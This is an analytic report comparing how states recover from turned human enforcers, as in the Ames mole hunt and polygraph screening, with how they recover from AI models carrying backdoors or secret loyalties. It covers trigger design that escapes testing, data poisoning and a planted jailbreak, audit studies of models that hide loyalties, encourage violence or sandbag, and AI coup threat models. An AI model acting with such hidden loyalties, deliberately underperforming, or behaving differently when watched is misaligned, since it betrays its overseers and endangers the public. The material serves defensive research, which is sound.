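# Recovering from turned enforcers: purging people compared with rolling back and retraining models

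## What it means for an enforcer to be turned, and how states try to recover

An enforcer, in this report, is any person or machine that carries out a state's coercion, including soldiers, police officers, security agents, armed drones, and the systems that pick targets or watch a population. An enforcer is turned, or compromised, when a hidden change makes it serve someone other than those it is meant to obey. Intelligence services have long turned people, but turning machines is a newer problem because until recently few machines made decisions worth corrupting. A state can jail a turned officer but cannot restore him to what he was before he was recruited, whereas it may be able to restore a model, the trained program that makes an AI system's decisions, to what it was before the compromise.

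In one invented case, a colonel commands the guard at a president's residence. A foreign intelligence service finds out about his gambling debts and pays them. For three years he does his job well, reports the president's movements to his handler and promotes a dozen officers, two of whom he has also recruited. Then one night he sends the guards at the gate to the wrong side of the compound.

In the other case, a border police force flies 600 patrol drones that all run the same model. Shortly before a scheduled update, an engineer at the supplier swaps the approved file for one altered to ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern painted on its roof. By morning all 600 drones are running it. They pass every acceptance test because no test vehicle has the pattern. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a similar drone that works normally until it detects a visual marker, then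 fails to engage. They judge such tampering to be technically feasible already.

The colonel has real counterparts. A bomb killed the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in a guarded Tehran compound in July 2024. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Mossad Reportedly Hired Iranian Agents to Plant Bombs in Haniyeh's Residence*, an official of Iran's Revolutionary Guards blamed agents whom Israel's Mossad had hired from Ansar al-Mahdi, the unit that protects senior officials. The public record has no case like that of the drones, and no state has reported recovering a fleet of AI enforcers from a hidden loyalty, so the evidence on machines comes from experiments and from incidents in other kinds of system. Militaries are already exposed, though. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support operational targeting.

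### What states do about people

A mole hunt is an investigation to find a suspected enemy agent inside one's own service. A successful one ends in the arrest of a particular person on evidence. A purge removes many officials on suspicion or association, without proof against each one. Rotation moves officials between posts on a schedule so that corrupt or disloyal ties do not last, and a service can do it without suspecting anyone.

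Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these is happening, or whether there was a compromise at all. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. The commander of his Presidential Honor Guard, Javier Marcano Tábata, lost his post within days, and WLRN (2026) dates his successor's command from 6 January. Rumours of treason followed, but people with knowledge of the regime told the Miami Herald (*Power begins to shift in Venezuela as rivals battle for control*) that he was removed because he controlled too much firepower and had lost the patron who made that acceptable, not because he was suspected of treason. At least 14 senior officers associated with him then disappeared from view.

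Somebody may still have betrayed Maduro. Michigan Public (2026) said inside help was unconfirmed, but cited a New York Times report that a CIA source in the government had tracked his location. Five months later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that longtime loyalists were still voicing rumours of an insider's betrayal. The removals are therefore poor evidence that Marcano Tábata was a traitor, or that the state found the real one, if there was one.

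### How a model is made, and where an attacker can alter it

A model is, roughly, a very large formula. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the learned numbers inside it, of which there may be billions. Training sets these numbers. They start out random; a training program shows the model an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

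new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The program repeats this over a vast number of examples. It applies the same rule whoever supplied the example, so a planted example changes the weights just as one supplied in good faith does. The finished file does not record which examples changed which weights.

Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights at one moment in its training or service, and can resume from any of them. They can fine-tune a saved model, for instance, by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as aerial photographs of one border. Once they approve a version, they can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and sign it so that others can check their copies. Then they copy the file onto servers or devices, where other software loads it and supplies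 its instructions and settings.

An attacker can interfere at four places along this path, and a remedy that reaches one may leave the others alone.

The instructions and settings are the easiest part to repair. A language model runs under standing instructions called a system prompt; a patrol drone has boundaries, alert thresholds and perhaps a list of vehicles to ignore. Editing these takes no skill in machine learning, and an operator who notices the change can restore the approved version in minutes. But restoring it may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the password for a behaviour already hidden in the weights. Restoring the prompt would then remove the password but leave the behaviour, which anyone who supplied the password again could trigger.

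An attacker who targets the weights themselves either trains the approved model further or swaps in a file prepared elsewhere, as the engineer did. Often the aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is how often the model shows the hidden behaviour when the trigger is there. The natural remedy is rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, which works if that version predates the change and nobody has tampered with the archive. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model in service with that of the reference copy, which would catch the engineer's swap. But a matching hash only proves that the file is the one somebody approved, so the check would miss a file that was already bad when it was approved.

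Rolling back a model's weights does not fix the other software on the device. A drone's other programs could feed false images to a clean model or discard its alerts. The remedy is reimaging, which means wiping the device and reinstalling its software from a trusted copy, but the system that distributes that copy can also be compromised. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* describes how hackers broke into the servers that deliver "1001", software that converts consumer drones for Russian military use in Ukraine. The developers rated the risk of malicious code in the software itself as extremely low but still advised operators to disconnect their terminals. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* reports that hundreds of service centres had to stop using their terminals, which paused the conversion work. No AI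 model is known to have been involved, but a state reimaging a fleet of AI drones would depend on a similar distribution system.

The deepest place to attack a model is its training data and tools. Poisoned data is training examples planted to give a model a behaviour its developer does not want. An outsider can plant examples on the public internet and hope they survive filtering into the huge general datasets used early in training. Poisoning the smaller private datasets used later usually requires someone inside. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also describe a real-world case from 2025, in which a lone researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" planted text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users get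 past its safety limits.

Rollback can undo data poisoning only if a checkpoint from before the poisoning survives. Otherwise the developer has to retrain the model on cleaned data, either from the start or from a checkpoint believed to be clean. Even retraining can fail if the tools used for it are compromised. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes one of the most worrying attacks as a secretly loyal model tampering with AI development so that later models inherit its loyalty. If a developer used such a model to write the training code for its replacement, the replacement might have the same loyalty.

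A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in a model to advance a particular actor's interests. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls that actor the principal and classifies loyalties by whether the model needs a narrow trigger or always looks for opportunities, and by whether it takes one fixed action or chooses whatever would help. The patrol drones are at the narrow end of both scales. Banerjee and Aarne use "secret loyalty" only for models that scheme for an attacker without any trigger, and call the narrow kind a backdoor. The wider usage, which covers both kinds, suits a comparison with spies better because a spy may also be recruited for a single job.

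The definition includes intent, which is hard to prove. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from information the model had about its own origins. If so, the model had no secret loyalty, but its answers would have looked the same if it had. An investigator faces a similar problem in deciding whether a guard commander left a gate open out of treachery or incompetence.

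### Judging a recovery

Someone who has to say whether a recovery has worked needs to know how easily the compromise can be discovered, bounded and reversed.

Discovery means learning that there is a compromise at all. Even good vetting can miss one. The guards at Haniyeh's compound had passed many tests and security investigations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Man on the inside* (2024), yet an insider reportedly got the bomb in. Discovery is hard partly because of the base rate, the share of a population that is compromised. If one guard in a thousand is a spy, even a careful test will probably produce more false positives (loyal people, or clean models, that it marks as compromised) than correct detections. The 600 drones share one file, so a finding about the file holds for every faithful copy of it, but that finding is hard to get. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*,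 Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small models with hidden loyalties and found that auditors working only from the models' behaviour seldom caught them.

Bounding a compromise means finding out which people, copies and past decisions it affects. Iran's response to the Haniyeh assassination in 2024 suggests that the state did not know. FDD's Long War Journal's *Mass arrests and conflicting narratives following the Haniyeh assassination* (2024) relays one report of more than 20 arrests, including senior intelligence officers and guesthouse staff, and another of some 40 arrests in the protection unit alone. Copies of a model are easier to count than an officer's friends, but what the copies have done can be harder to establish. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company that discovers, nine months after release, that its coding model has been slipping security holes into its users' software. By then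 the model has written nearly all new code in the country and nobody can tell the safe code from the bad, so users end up rewriting years of work, a much bigger job than replacing the model.

Reversal means getting back an enforcer that serves its proper commanders. With people, this usually means replacing them, because there is no earlier copy of a person to restore. With a model, the developer can restore a checkpoint from before it was turned, if a clean one exists. Otherwise the developer has to train the loyalty out, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lists as an open question whether anyone can do that without knowing what triggers it.

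A fourth question is how much capability a state loses by applying the remedy. A state can always get rid of a compromise by getting rid of the enforcers. Stalin's purge of the Red Army is the usual warning. On a much smaller scale, the disappearances in Caracas disrupted the guard's command structure, according to the Miami Herald's sources. Rolling back a model discards whatever it has learned since the checkpoint, and drones don't patrol while they wait for a clean image.

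### Disloyalty and lawful refusal

By all of these tests, a recovery succeeds if the enforcers go back to obeying whoever is meant to command them, whether that is an elected government or a dictator. The tests don't measure whether the commander deserves to be obeyed, which is sometimes the more important question.

Rulers have a reason to stretch the word "compromise" to cover disobedience. An officer who openly refuses an unlawful order to fire on a crowd has not been turned, since he hides nothing and no foreign service is paying him. But to the ruler who gave the order, he may look a lot like a colonel secretly paid by a foreign service, and one purge can remove them both.

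The law does not always distinguish the cases clearly either. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion when a senior American commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force in ways that might violate the public's constitutional liberties. Dehn (2022), in *The Good Officer*, observes that a president can abuse power without plainly breaking any law, and that political appointees in the Justice Department tend to write opinions that give him legal cover. So an officer may be right to refuse an order that the government's lawyers have approved, but he may also be wrong about the law.

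*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) makes the case for worrying about turned enforcers that are machines. Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and officials to govern, and the paper argues that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Machines that fully replaced soldiers could remove that check. A head of state who is also the formal head of the military has a respectable-sounding reason to ask for weapons that obey him, and these might be rushed into service during a war scare. In one of the paper's scenarios, the military trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, and when the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out the illegal order.

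Those robots would not count as compromised in the sense used here, because nothing about them is hidden. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes the same distinction, because governance and public scrutiny can possibly deal with an overt loyalty but a secret one is designed to evade them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties. An executive at an AI company could plant a loyalty in the company's internal systems, and those systems could pass it on through later generations until a military buys one. Testing at the point of purchase might come too late, and if one company were far ahead of the rest, there might be nobody else competent to vet its product. The plotters wouldn't need to turn every weapon, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

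The argument depends on AI becoming much more capable than it was in April 2025, and on militaries being willing to hand over whole jobs to it. The paper also concedes that there will be pressure to build systems that follow the law, and that detection may improve. It describes the military AI of its time as designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for legality. If that is accurate, a ruler has little resistance to remove from the machines so far, and the operators are still the ones who can refuse an illegal order.

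That could change if states follow the paper's advice to build autonomous weapons that sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists that it is legal. The paper also raises the possibility of a hard rule against these weapons firing on citizens at home. If a state built them, a ruler could call a refusal a malfunction, have engineers fine-tune it away, and send the result to every unit in one update, using the same process that removes a foreign backdoor. To do this to an officer corps, he would have to arrest and replace people, and the remaining officers would notice. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several parties authorise any new model before it goes into service, with independent verification that the installed version is the authorised one. They propose this as a defence against attackers, but it would also hinder a ruler trying to retrain a refusal out of the fleet, at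 least if he does not appoint all of the parties.

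## Finding out that people have been turned

States often learn about a turned officer from the service that turned him. According to *Treason 101*, an undated leaflet on a US government website, information from a defector, or from an agent or friend inside the foreign service, exposed about half of the Americans arrested for espionage who had held a security clearance. The leaflet gives no source for that figure, but *Treasonous Tides* (Ruder, 2025) reports a similar one. It covers more than 50 cases in the US Navy and Marine Corps between 1898 and 2010, and more than half of those traitors came to the Navy's attention because someone discreetly gave it very sensitive counterintelligence information.

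A tip like this can settle a case in weeks. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes the defection to the United States in August 1985 of Vitaly Yurchenko, a colonel in the KGB, the Soviet security service. He had seen cables about a former CIA employee called "Robert", whom the CIA soon identified as Edward Lee Howard, an employee it had dismissed two years before. But an agency can't choose when someone will defect, and defectors sometimes know very little. In August 1990 another defector told the CIA that the KGB had recruited a CIA officer in the 1970s, a man with expensive tastes who had served in Moscow. Investigators spent more than a year trying to identify him before they decided that the lead was unreliable.

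Counterintelligence officers also watch the places where would-be spies have to go. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997) collected the cases of 139 Americans charged with spying. At least 16 of them had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets for sale, and the FBI met them, bought what they had and arrested them.

This kind of watching got better after 1978, when a new law let a special court approve wiretaps in secret, which made the evidence usable at trial. Of the spies in Taylor and Snow's data, the authorities caught 23% on their first attempt between 1945 and 1977, and 38% from 1978 on. Taylor and Snow give the law much of the credit, but they were also amazed at how stupid many of the spies were, and they worry that one with good technique might be very difficult to catch.

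Some of the other cases came to light through relatives or confessions. The former wife of John Walker, a Navy radioman who spied for about two decades, reported him to the FBI. In December 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guarding the US embassy in Vienna, confessed to a CIA officer that he had been involved with the KGB at his previous post in Moscow. Confessions still need checking, like any other lead. After Lonetree confessed, a fellow guard told investigators that Lonetree had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy. The guard later retracted this, but by then the CIA and other agencies had spent months trying to establish whether it had happened.

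### The search for Aldrich Ames

Sometimes the only sign of a turned officer is that things keep going wrong. The CIA learned it had a problem this way in 1985, but almost nine years passed before an arrest.

Aldrich Ames was the CIA's counterintelligence chief for Soviet operations, so his job included judging whether the agency's Soviet sources had been exposed. In debt after a divorce, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington on 16 April 1985 and left an envelope asking for $50,000, which the KGB paid him a month later. On 13 June he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the most important Soviet sources of the CIA and FBI. He later said he named them partly to protect himself, since they were best placed to find out about him and tell the CIA. His reasoning was sound if tips from the other side expose about half of all spies.

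The losses began to show within months. The CIA learned of one arrest in September 1985, another in December and a third in January 1986. The Soviets later executed all three men. Howard had not known about any of them. By the autumn of 1986, as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations had failed or run into trouble.

The KGB's haste in arresting the people Ames named surprised the CIA's spy catchers. A service with a well-placed mole would normally leave most of the people he names alone for a while, because arresting them all at once suggests that somebody named them. A more patient enemy might not have raised suspicion. Ames's handlers told him that they regretted the quick arrests, and that their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

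Even so, the losses had several other possible explanations. The KGB might have broken into the CIA's communications. A senior official who reviewed the cases concluded that each had problems that could account for its failure. In January 1986 the Soviet division sharply cut the number of people who knew about new sources, and the new sources seemed to survive. Years later, this led some people to conclude that whatever had caused the losses had stopped. The Lonetree case then occupied the CIA's investigators until August 1987.

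The KGB encouraged all this. It spread word among its own people that Howard was to blame, and it got a source who was already under arrest to contact someone in the United States as if nothing were wrong. In June 1988 it sent one of its officers to tell the CIA that five of the lost cases had failed because of poor technique. Analysts spent much of the next two years on that story.

Very few people were looking. The CIA's task force, set up in October 1986, had four members, two of them retired officers, and drew up no formal list of suspects. The FBI had lost two sources of its own and put six people on the problem. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) found that as many as 250 employees in the FBI's Washington office alone had probably known about those two sources. The FBI team checked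 none of them for sudden wealth or unreported meetings with Soviets, and then reported that it had found no evidence of a current spy in the FBI. (There was one, Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI arrested in 2001.)

In November 1989 a colleague who knew Ames well reported that he was living beyond his means. An investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no sign of a mortgage, and in January 1990 the Treasury Department supplied records of three large cash transactions. That might have been enough to solve the case. But the investigator left that month for a two-month training course, nobody took over his work, and when he came back his superiors gave him other leads.

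He also had a reason to be careful about treating unexplained money as evidence. He had recently spent a year investigating another officer in the same division who lived far beyond his salary, and found that the officer's spouse had an inheritance. Ames told people that his Colombian wife came from a rich family. In July 1991 a CIA officer sent to Bogotá reported, on thin evidence, that the family was prominent and financially stable.

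Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying, in 1986 and 1991. In 1986 he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had approached him, explained that his work made him sensitive about the subject, and passed. In April 1991 he reacted to a question about concealed foreign contacts, came back four days later to a different examiner, and passed again. The CIA had just completed a background check in which one colleague said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, but nobody gave it to the polygraph examiners. The investigators heard that Ames had passed, which made them less suspicious. They put the inquiry on hold that autumn.

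A joint team of two CIA and two FBI staff, set up in 1991, finally succeeded. It listed 198 CIA employees who had had access to the lost cases and picked out 29 for closer attention, a choice that its members admitted relied more on judgment than on systematic method. The CIA did not ask for Ames's bank and credit card records until 1992. That August, one member of the team compared his deposits with his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, whom he was supposedly trying to recruit. Ames had usually deposited a large sum of cash on the business day after a meeting.

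The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that investigators could have obtained the same records in 1987 or 1988, and could have worked out by then that only about forty CIA employees had known about all the lost cases. So the delay had less to do with Ames's skill than with the two agencies' failure to investigate together. Ames drank heavily, once left secret papers on the New York subway, and spent at least $1.4 million between 1985 and 1993, when his take-home salary totaled $336,000.

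The FBI had identified him but didn't have enough evidence to convict him. It opened a full investigation in 1993, tapped his telephone, put a tracking device in his car and searched his rubbish, where it found a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá. It never caught him handing anything over. The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994 because he was due to travel to Moscow for work that month and it could not delay the trip again without alerting him.

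Taylor and Snow add that the CIA may have been looking for the wrong kind of person. James Angleton, who led its mole hunt in the 1960s, ran its counterintelligence while ideology was fading as a motive for spying and money was becoming more important. An agency that expected a committed communist like the British traitor Kim Philby might have overlooked signs of unexplained money, such as a new Jaguar.

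### How long spies last

Nine years is a long time to spy, but many others have spied for five. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) collects the known cases of 209 Americans involved in espionage or closely related crimes and groups them by when they started.

| How long the spying lasted | Started 1947–1979 (68 people) | Started 1980–1989 (74 people) | Started 1990–2015 (67 people) |
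|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Part of the steady fall in long careers, which Herbig calls heartening, comes from a change in who was trying to spy. In the 1980s a wave of young enlisted men tried to sell secrets and usually failed, which raised the number of interceptions and lowered every other percentage in that column. Among people who succeeded in passing secrets, the share who lasted five years or more was 40% in the earliest group, 42% in the 1980s group and 25% in the latest. By this measure, spies who passed secrets in the 1980s were no easier to catch than those from earlier decades.

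The drop to 25% looks more like progress, but the latest group has also had less time to be found out. Someone who started in 2012 could not have reached five years by 2015, when the data stop. Someone who started in 2000 and has never been caught isn't in the table, but would be added to the bottom row if the FBI arrested him. Herbig had to add some earlier spies who came to light only after the previous edition in 2008. The latest group also contains more leakers, illegal exporters and unregistered foreign agents, so its crimes are not quite the same as those of earlier groups.

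Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that nobody has uncovered or made public. The people who are best at hiding are the most likely to be missing, so the true share of long careers could be higher in every period. All 209 cases are also American, and there is no strong reason to expect the same figures in Iran or Venezuela.

These cases are also an imperfect guide to enforcers. Most of these people passed on information, often repeatedly, and a spy who does that for years gives the side he is betraying many chances to notice. A bodyguard recruited to plant one bomb may do nothing suspicious until he plants it. A state that relies on unexplained losses to detect him will find out only after it has lost the person he was guarding.

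### Testing everyone

An alternative is to test all staff before anything goes wrong. The CIA did this with the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. An examiner reads the charts and judges whether the person was lying.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example in which an agency polygraphs all 10,000 of its employees, 10 of whom are spies. The examiners can fail people on weak signs of deception (a sensitive setting) or only on strong ones (a strict setting).

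| | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive setting | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Strict setting | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

On the sensitive setting, the agency catches most of its spies but also fails about 200 loyal people for each spy it catches. On the strict setting, only 39 loyal people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

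The reason is the low base rate. The number of loyal people who fail for each spy caught is:

(share of loyal staff who fail ÷ share of spies who fail) × (number of loyal staff ÷ number of spies)

On the sensitive setting, 16% of loyal staff and 80% of spies fail. The test isn't bad, since a spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee. But there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, so about 200 loyal employees fail for each spy who does (0.2 × 999). No improvement in the test can change the ratio of loyal employees to spies. If the same examiners tested 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, only one innocent person would fail for every five guilty ones.

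For a test that catches eight spies out of ten to fail only one loyal employee per spy caught, no more than about 8 in 10,000 loyal employees could fail it. In the example, about 1,600 in 10,000 do.

The example also assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which the National Research Council thought real screening very unlikely to reach. At that level, if you picked one spy and one loyal employee at random, the spy would show the stronger signs of deception 90% of the time. The 57 studies the Council relied on concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, where the examiner can ask about one known event. A screening examiner has to ask something vague, such as whether you have ever disclosed secrets to an unauthorised person. Spies may also learn to control their reactions, although Ames said that the KGB gave him no training and just told him to relax.

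One spy per thousand employees may also be too high an estimate. The council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. If there were really ten, the base rate would be 1 in 10,000, and the sensitive setting would fail about 2,000 loyal people for each spy. The ratio is better for a service that an enemy has thoroughly penetrated. If one in every 50 officers were a spy, about ten loyal people would fail for each spy, which a ruthless government might accept.

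Testing fewer people is a much better way to improve the odds. The CIA could do this after its losses of 1985, because only someone who knew about the lost cases could have betrayed them. If one of the forty people with broad access was the mole, the same hypothetical test would fail about six innocent people along with him, and a small team can investigate seven people properly. The test would still miss one mole in five, and Ames, who was on the list, had already passed two polygraphs.

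A second test can reduce the number of suspects in a similar way, if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If the agency gave the 1,606 people who failed on the sensitive setting another test, equally good but completely independent, about six spies and 256 loyal people would fail both, or 40 loyal people per spy. Independence is hard to get because a nervous person who fails one polygraph will probably be nervous at the next. Doctors handle the same problem by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, but the council observed that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. It recommended that if agencies use the polygraph for screening at all, a failure should lead to a detailed investigation and not directly to a decision about someone's job.

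The polygraph still has some uses. Ames said he might not have started spying in April 1985 if he had known he would face a test the next year, so it may deter some people. People also admit things during the test. Howard lost his job at the CIA after making damaging admissions during one in 1983. But passing in 1986 gave Ames confidence, and the council warned that too much faith in the test can lead an agency to relax its other precautions.

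### Continuous vetting

Checking staff every five years leaves a lot of time for spying between checks. Under continuous vetting, computers keep checking staff against records such as arrests, debts and foreign travel. Behavioural monitoring looks for warning signs at work, such as an employee copying files unrelated to his job.

Financial checks and monitoring software can both shorten the time it takes to find someone who has been turned. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, made a reportable cash deposit of $13,000 in 1985, but the CIA didn't learn of it until it asked the Treasury in 1990. In the autumn of 1993 he was copying secret files onto floppy disks, and many of them had little to do with his work on narcotics. Monitoring software should notice that kind of copying. It would have had more trouble with the documents he gave away in June 1985, because reading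 about Soviet sources was then his job.

The base rate problem remains. The National Research Council pointed out that its conclusions apply to any screening method of similar accuracy, whatever it measures. Checking more often can make the problem worse. If a system wrongly flagged 1% of the loyal staff in the agency of 10,000 each month, and the errors fell at random, about 1,135 loyal employees would come under suspicion at least once in a year, while there would still be only ten spies to find.

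Unlike a failed polygraph, a flag from a bank record can be checked. An investigator can ask where the money came from and look for the will or loan agreement. Continuous vetting could therefore work with a fairly high rate of false alarms if the agency had enough investigators to clear them. The case of the officer with the rich spouse took the CIA's only investigator a year. At that speed, 1,135 flags would be unmanageable, but if software could resolve most of them by pulling the relevant records, the system might work better than anything available in 2003. To judge it, an agency would need to know how many loyal people it flags, how long each takes to clear, and how many known spies it would have caught.

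Herbig reports that 68% of the Americans who started spying since 1990 received no payment, so they would have had no mysterious deposits for investigators to find. And 44% held no current security clearance, so a vetting system that covers only clearance holders would not have covered them.

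## Finding out that a model has been compromised

Investigators can question a suspect model far more extensively than a person. Aldrich Ames took two polygraph tests in the nine years he spied, whereas investigators can put differently worded questions to a million identical copies of a model, none of which retains anything from earlier questions. They can also read every weight, though the weights are about as hard to interpret as a map of every connection in a suspect's brain. They can compare the model with an earlier version if one survives, and examine the training examples that produced the behaviour if the developer kept them.

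Banerjee and Aarne call a test black-box if it uses only a model's outputs, and white-box if it examines the weights. Either kind ought to be easier to run on a model than on a person. But whoever plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that testers are very unlikely to try.

### Why a rare trigger escapes testing

Suppose that a share p of all vehicles have the roof pattern that the 600 patrol drones ignore, and that inspectors test the drones' model on n vehicles picked at random. Then:

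chance that the inspectors miss the backdoor = (1 − p)ⁿ

If one vehicle in a million has the pattern, 100,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. If the attacker invented the pattern and hasn't painted it on anything yet, no number of random tests will find it.

The inspectors could instead try to guess the trigger, which for a language model is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²² possible strings of five. At a million attempts a second, trying them all would take about a billion years.

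Backdoors are often less exact than that. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, that parts of a trigger can work too. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger set off the hidden behaviour about half the time. If three correct tokens were enough, the billion-year search would take about a year. But they point out that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses. Banerjee and Aarne describe another precaution, a backdoor that needs two triggers at once. One might be a particular company's name, which the developer would have no reason to use in its tests.

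Even investigators who have seen the misbehaviour may be unable to work out what caused it. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action and looked for what triggered it, considering only meaningful triggers, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A border force that had watched a drone ignore a lorry might likewise not know whether the cause was the lorry's roof, the road or the time of day.

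### How a secret loyalty differs from a simple backdoor

The drones have a simple backdoor, with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. In the broadest kind of secret loyalty, the attacker chooses only whom the model should serve, and the model has to work out what would help that person or government and whether it is safe to act. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and intelligence to do this but might gain them soon.

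Investigators can check for a simple backdoor by looking for an input that reliably changes the model's output, but a broad loyalty may have no such trigger. A disloyal targeting system might fail to report a convoy at night but report the same convoy by day, when an operator was watching. It might also do nothing plainly wrong, but rate one faction's vehicles as slightly less threatening than everyone else's. Each rating could be defensible, and investigators would have to compare thousands of them to see the bias.

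A loyalty is in one respect easier to look for than a trigger. Almost anything can be a trigger, but only a limited number of governments, companies and politicians have the means and motive to subvert a state's weapons. Investigators can list them and test the model for loyalty to each.

The models that Lamerton and Roger built for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* fall between the two extremes. Each favours one politician. When a user expresses extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant. To check whom one of the models favoured, Lamerton and Roger repeated an audit with each of four other politicians in place of the favourite. The favourite stood out on three of the four scores.

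In that audit they already knew which circumstances would activate the loyalty. An investigator who knew neither the politician nor the circumstances would have to test combinations of the two. Testing 50 possible beneficiaries in 200 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each pairing, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a brute-force search too expensive to be practical. A state with its army at stake might disagree, since 200,000 conversations with a computer cost far less than a mole hunt. The bigger problem is that the 200 circumstances tested may not include the right ones.

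### Questioning the model

Lamerton and Roger made their models in three sizes, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. In the right circumstances, each showed its loyalty about 70% of the time. They then tried to expose it with five questioning techniques:

- asking the model directly
- writing the start of its answer and letting it continue
- writing the start of a private "scratchpad" in which it plans its answer
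- having it continue raw text outside the chat format
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

They tried each technique at different levels of knowledge, collecting 30 replies per model each time.

| What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any technique on any model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
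| Models can have secret loyalties, and what circumstances activate this one | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and which politician this one favours | 17% |

At a fifth level, the auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, so the audit could only confirm a suspicion.

The 17% means that five of 30 replies revealed the loyalty when the auditor asked the 7-billion-weight model directly. A rate that low can still be useful, because an auditor can ask a model such a question thousands of times, while someone vetting a person might get one chance. The auditor needs only a few revealing answers, provided that clean models don't give similar ones. In these tests they didn't, once a human had checked the results. The zeros are more worrying, because asking again doesn't help if the model never gives a revealing answer.

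Oddly, knowing who the politician was helped, but knowing the circumstances didn't help at all. This may be good for a state, which is more likely to know who its enemies are than what password they would choose.

Lamerton and Roger also used an automated auditor, an AI system that holds whole conversations with a model and scores them. It couldn't reliably tell the altered models from clean ones until they told it both the politician and the circumstances. Even then, the altered version of the smallest model showed the loyalty in only 8 of 20 conversations. The original gave loyal-looking answers in 14, so an investigator with only those two numbers would have accused the wrong model.

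Other hidden behaviours are easier to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the examined model to continue.

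Those figures slightly overstate the investigator's ability. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success. A security service given ten accusations, at most one of them true, would still have much to investigate. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, also show up in ordinary conversation, whereas a well-made loyalty would not. The better tools also lost most of their advantage on the models least likely to confess. However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

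Audits can also wrongly flag clean models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team hid sandbagging models, which deliberately underperform on tests, among harmless ones, and another team looked for them. The hiding team gave the harmless models strange habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors flagged all three harmless models and missed one sandbagging model. Polygraph examiners can make a similar mistake when a loyal employee is nervous.

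### Looking inside the model

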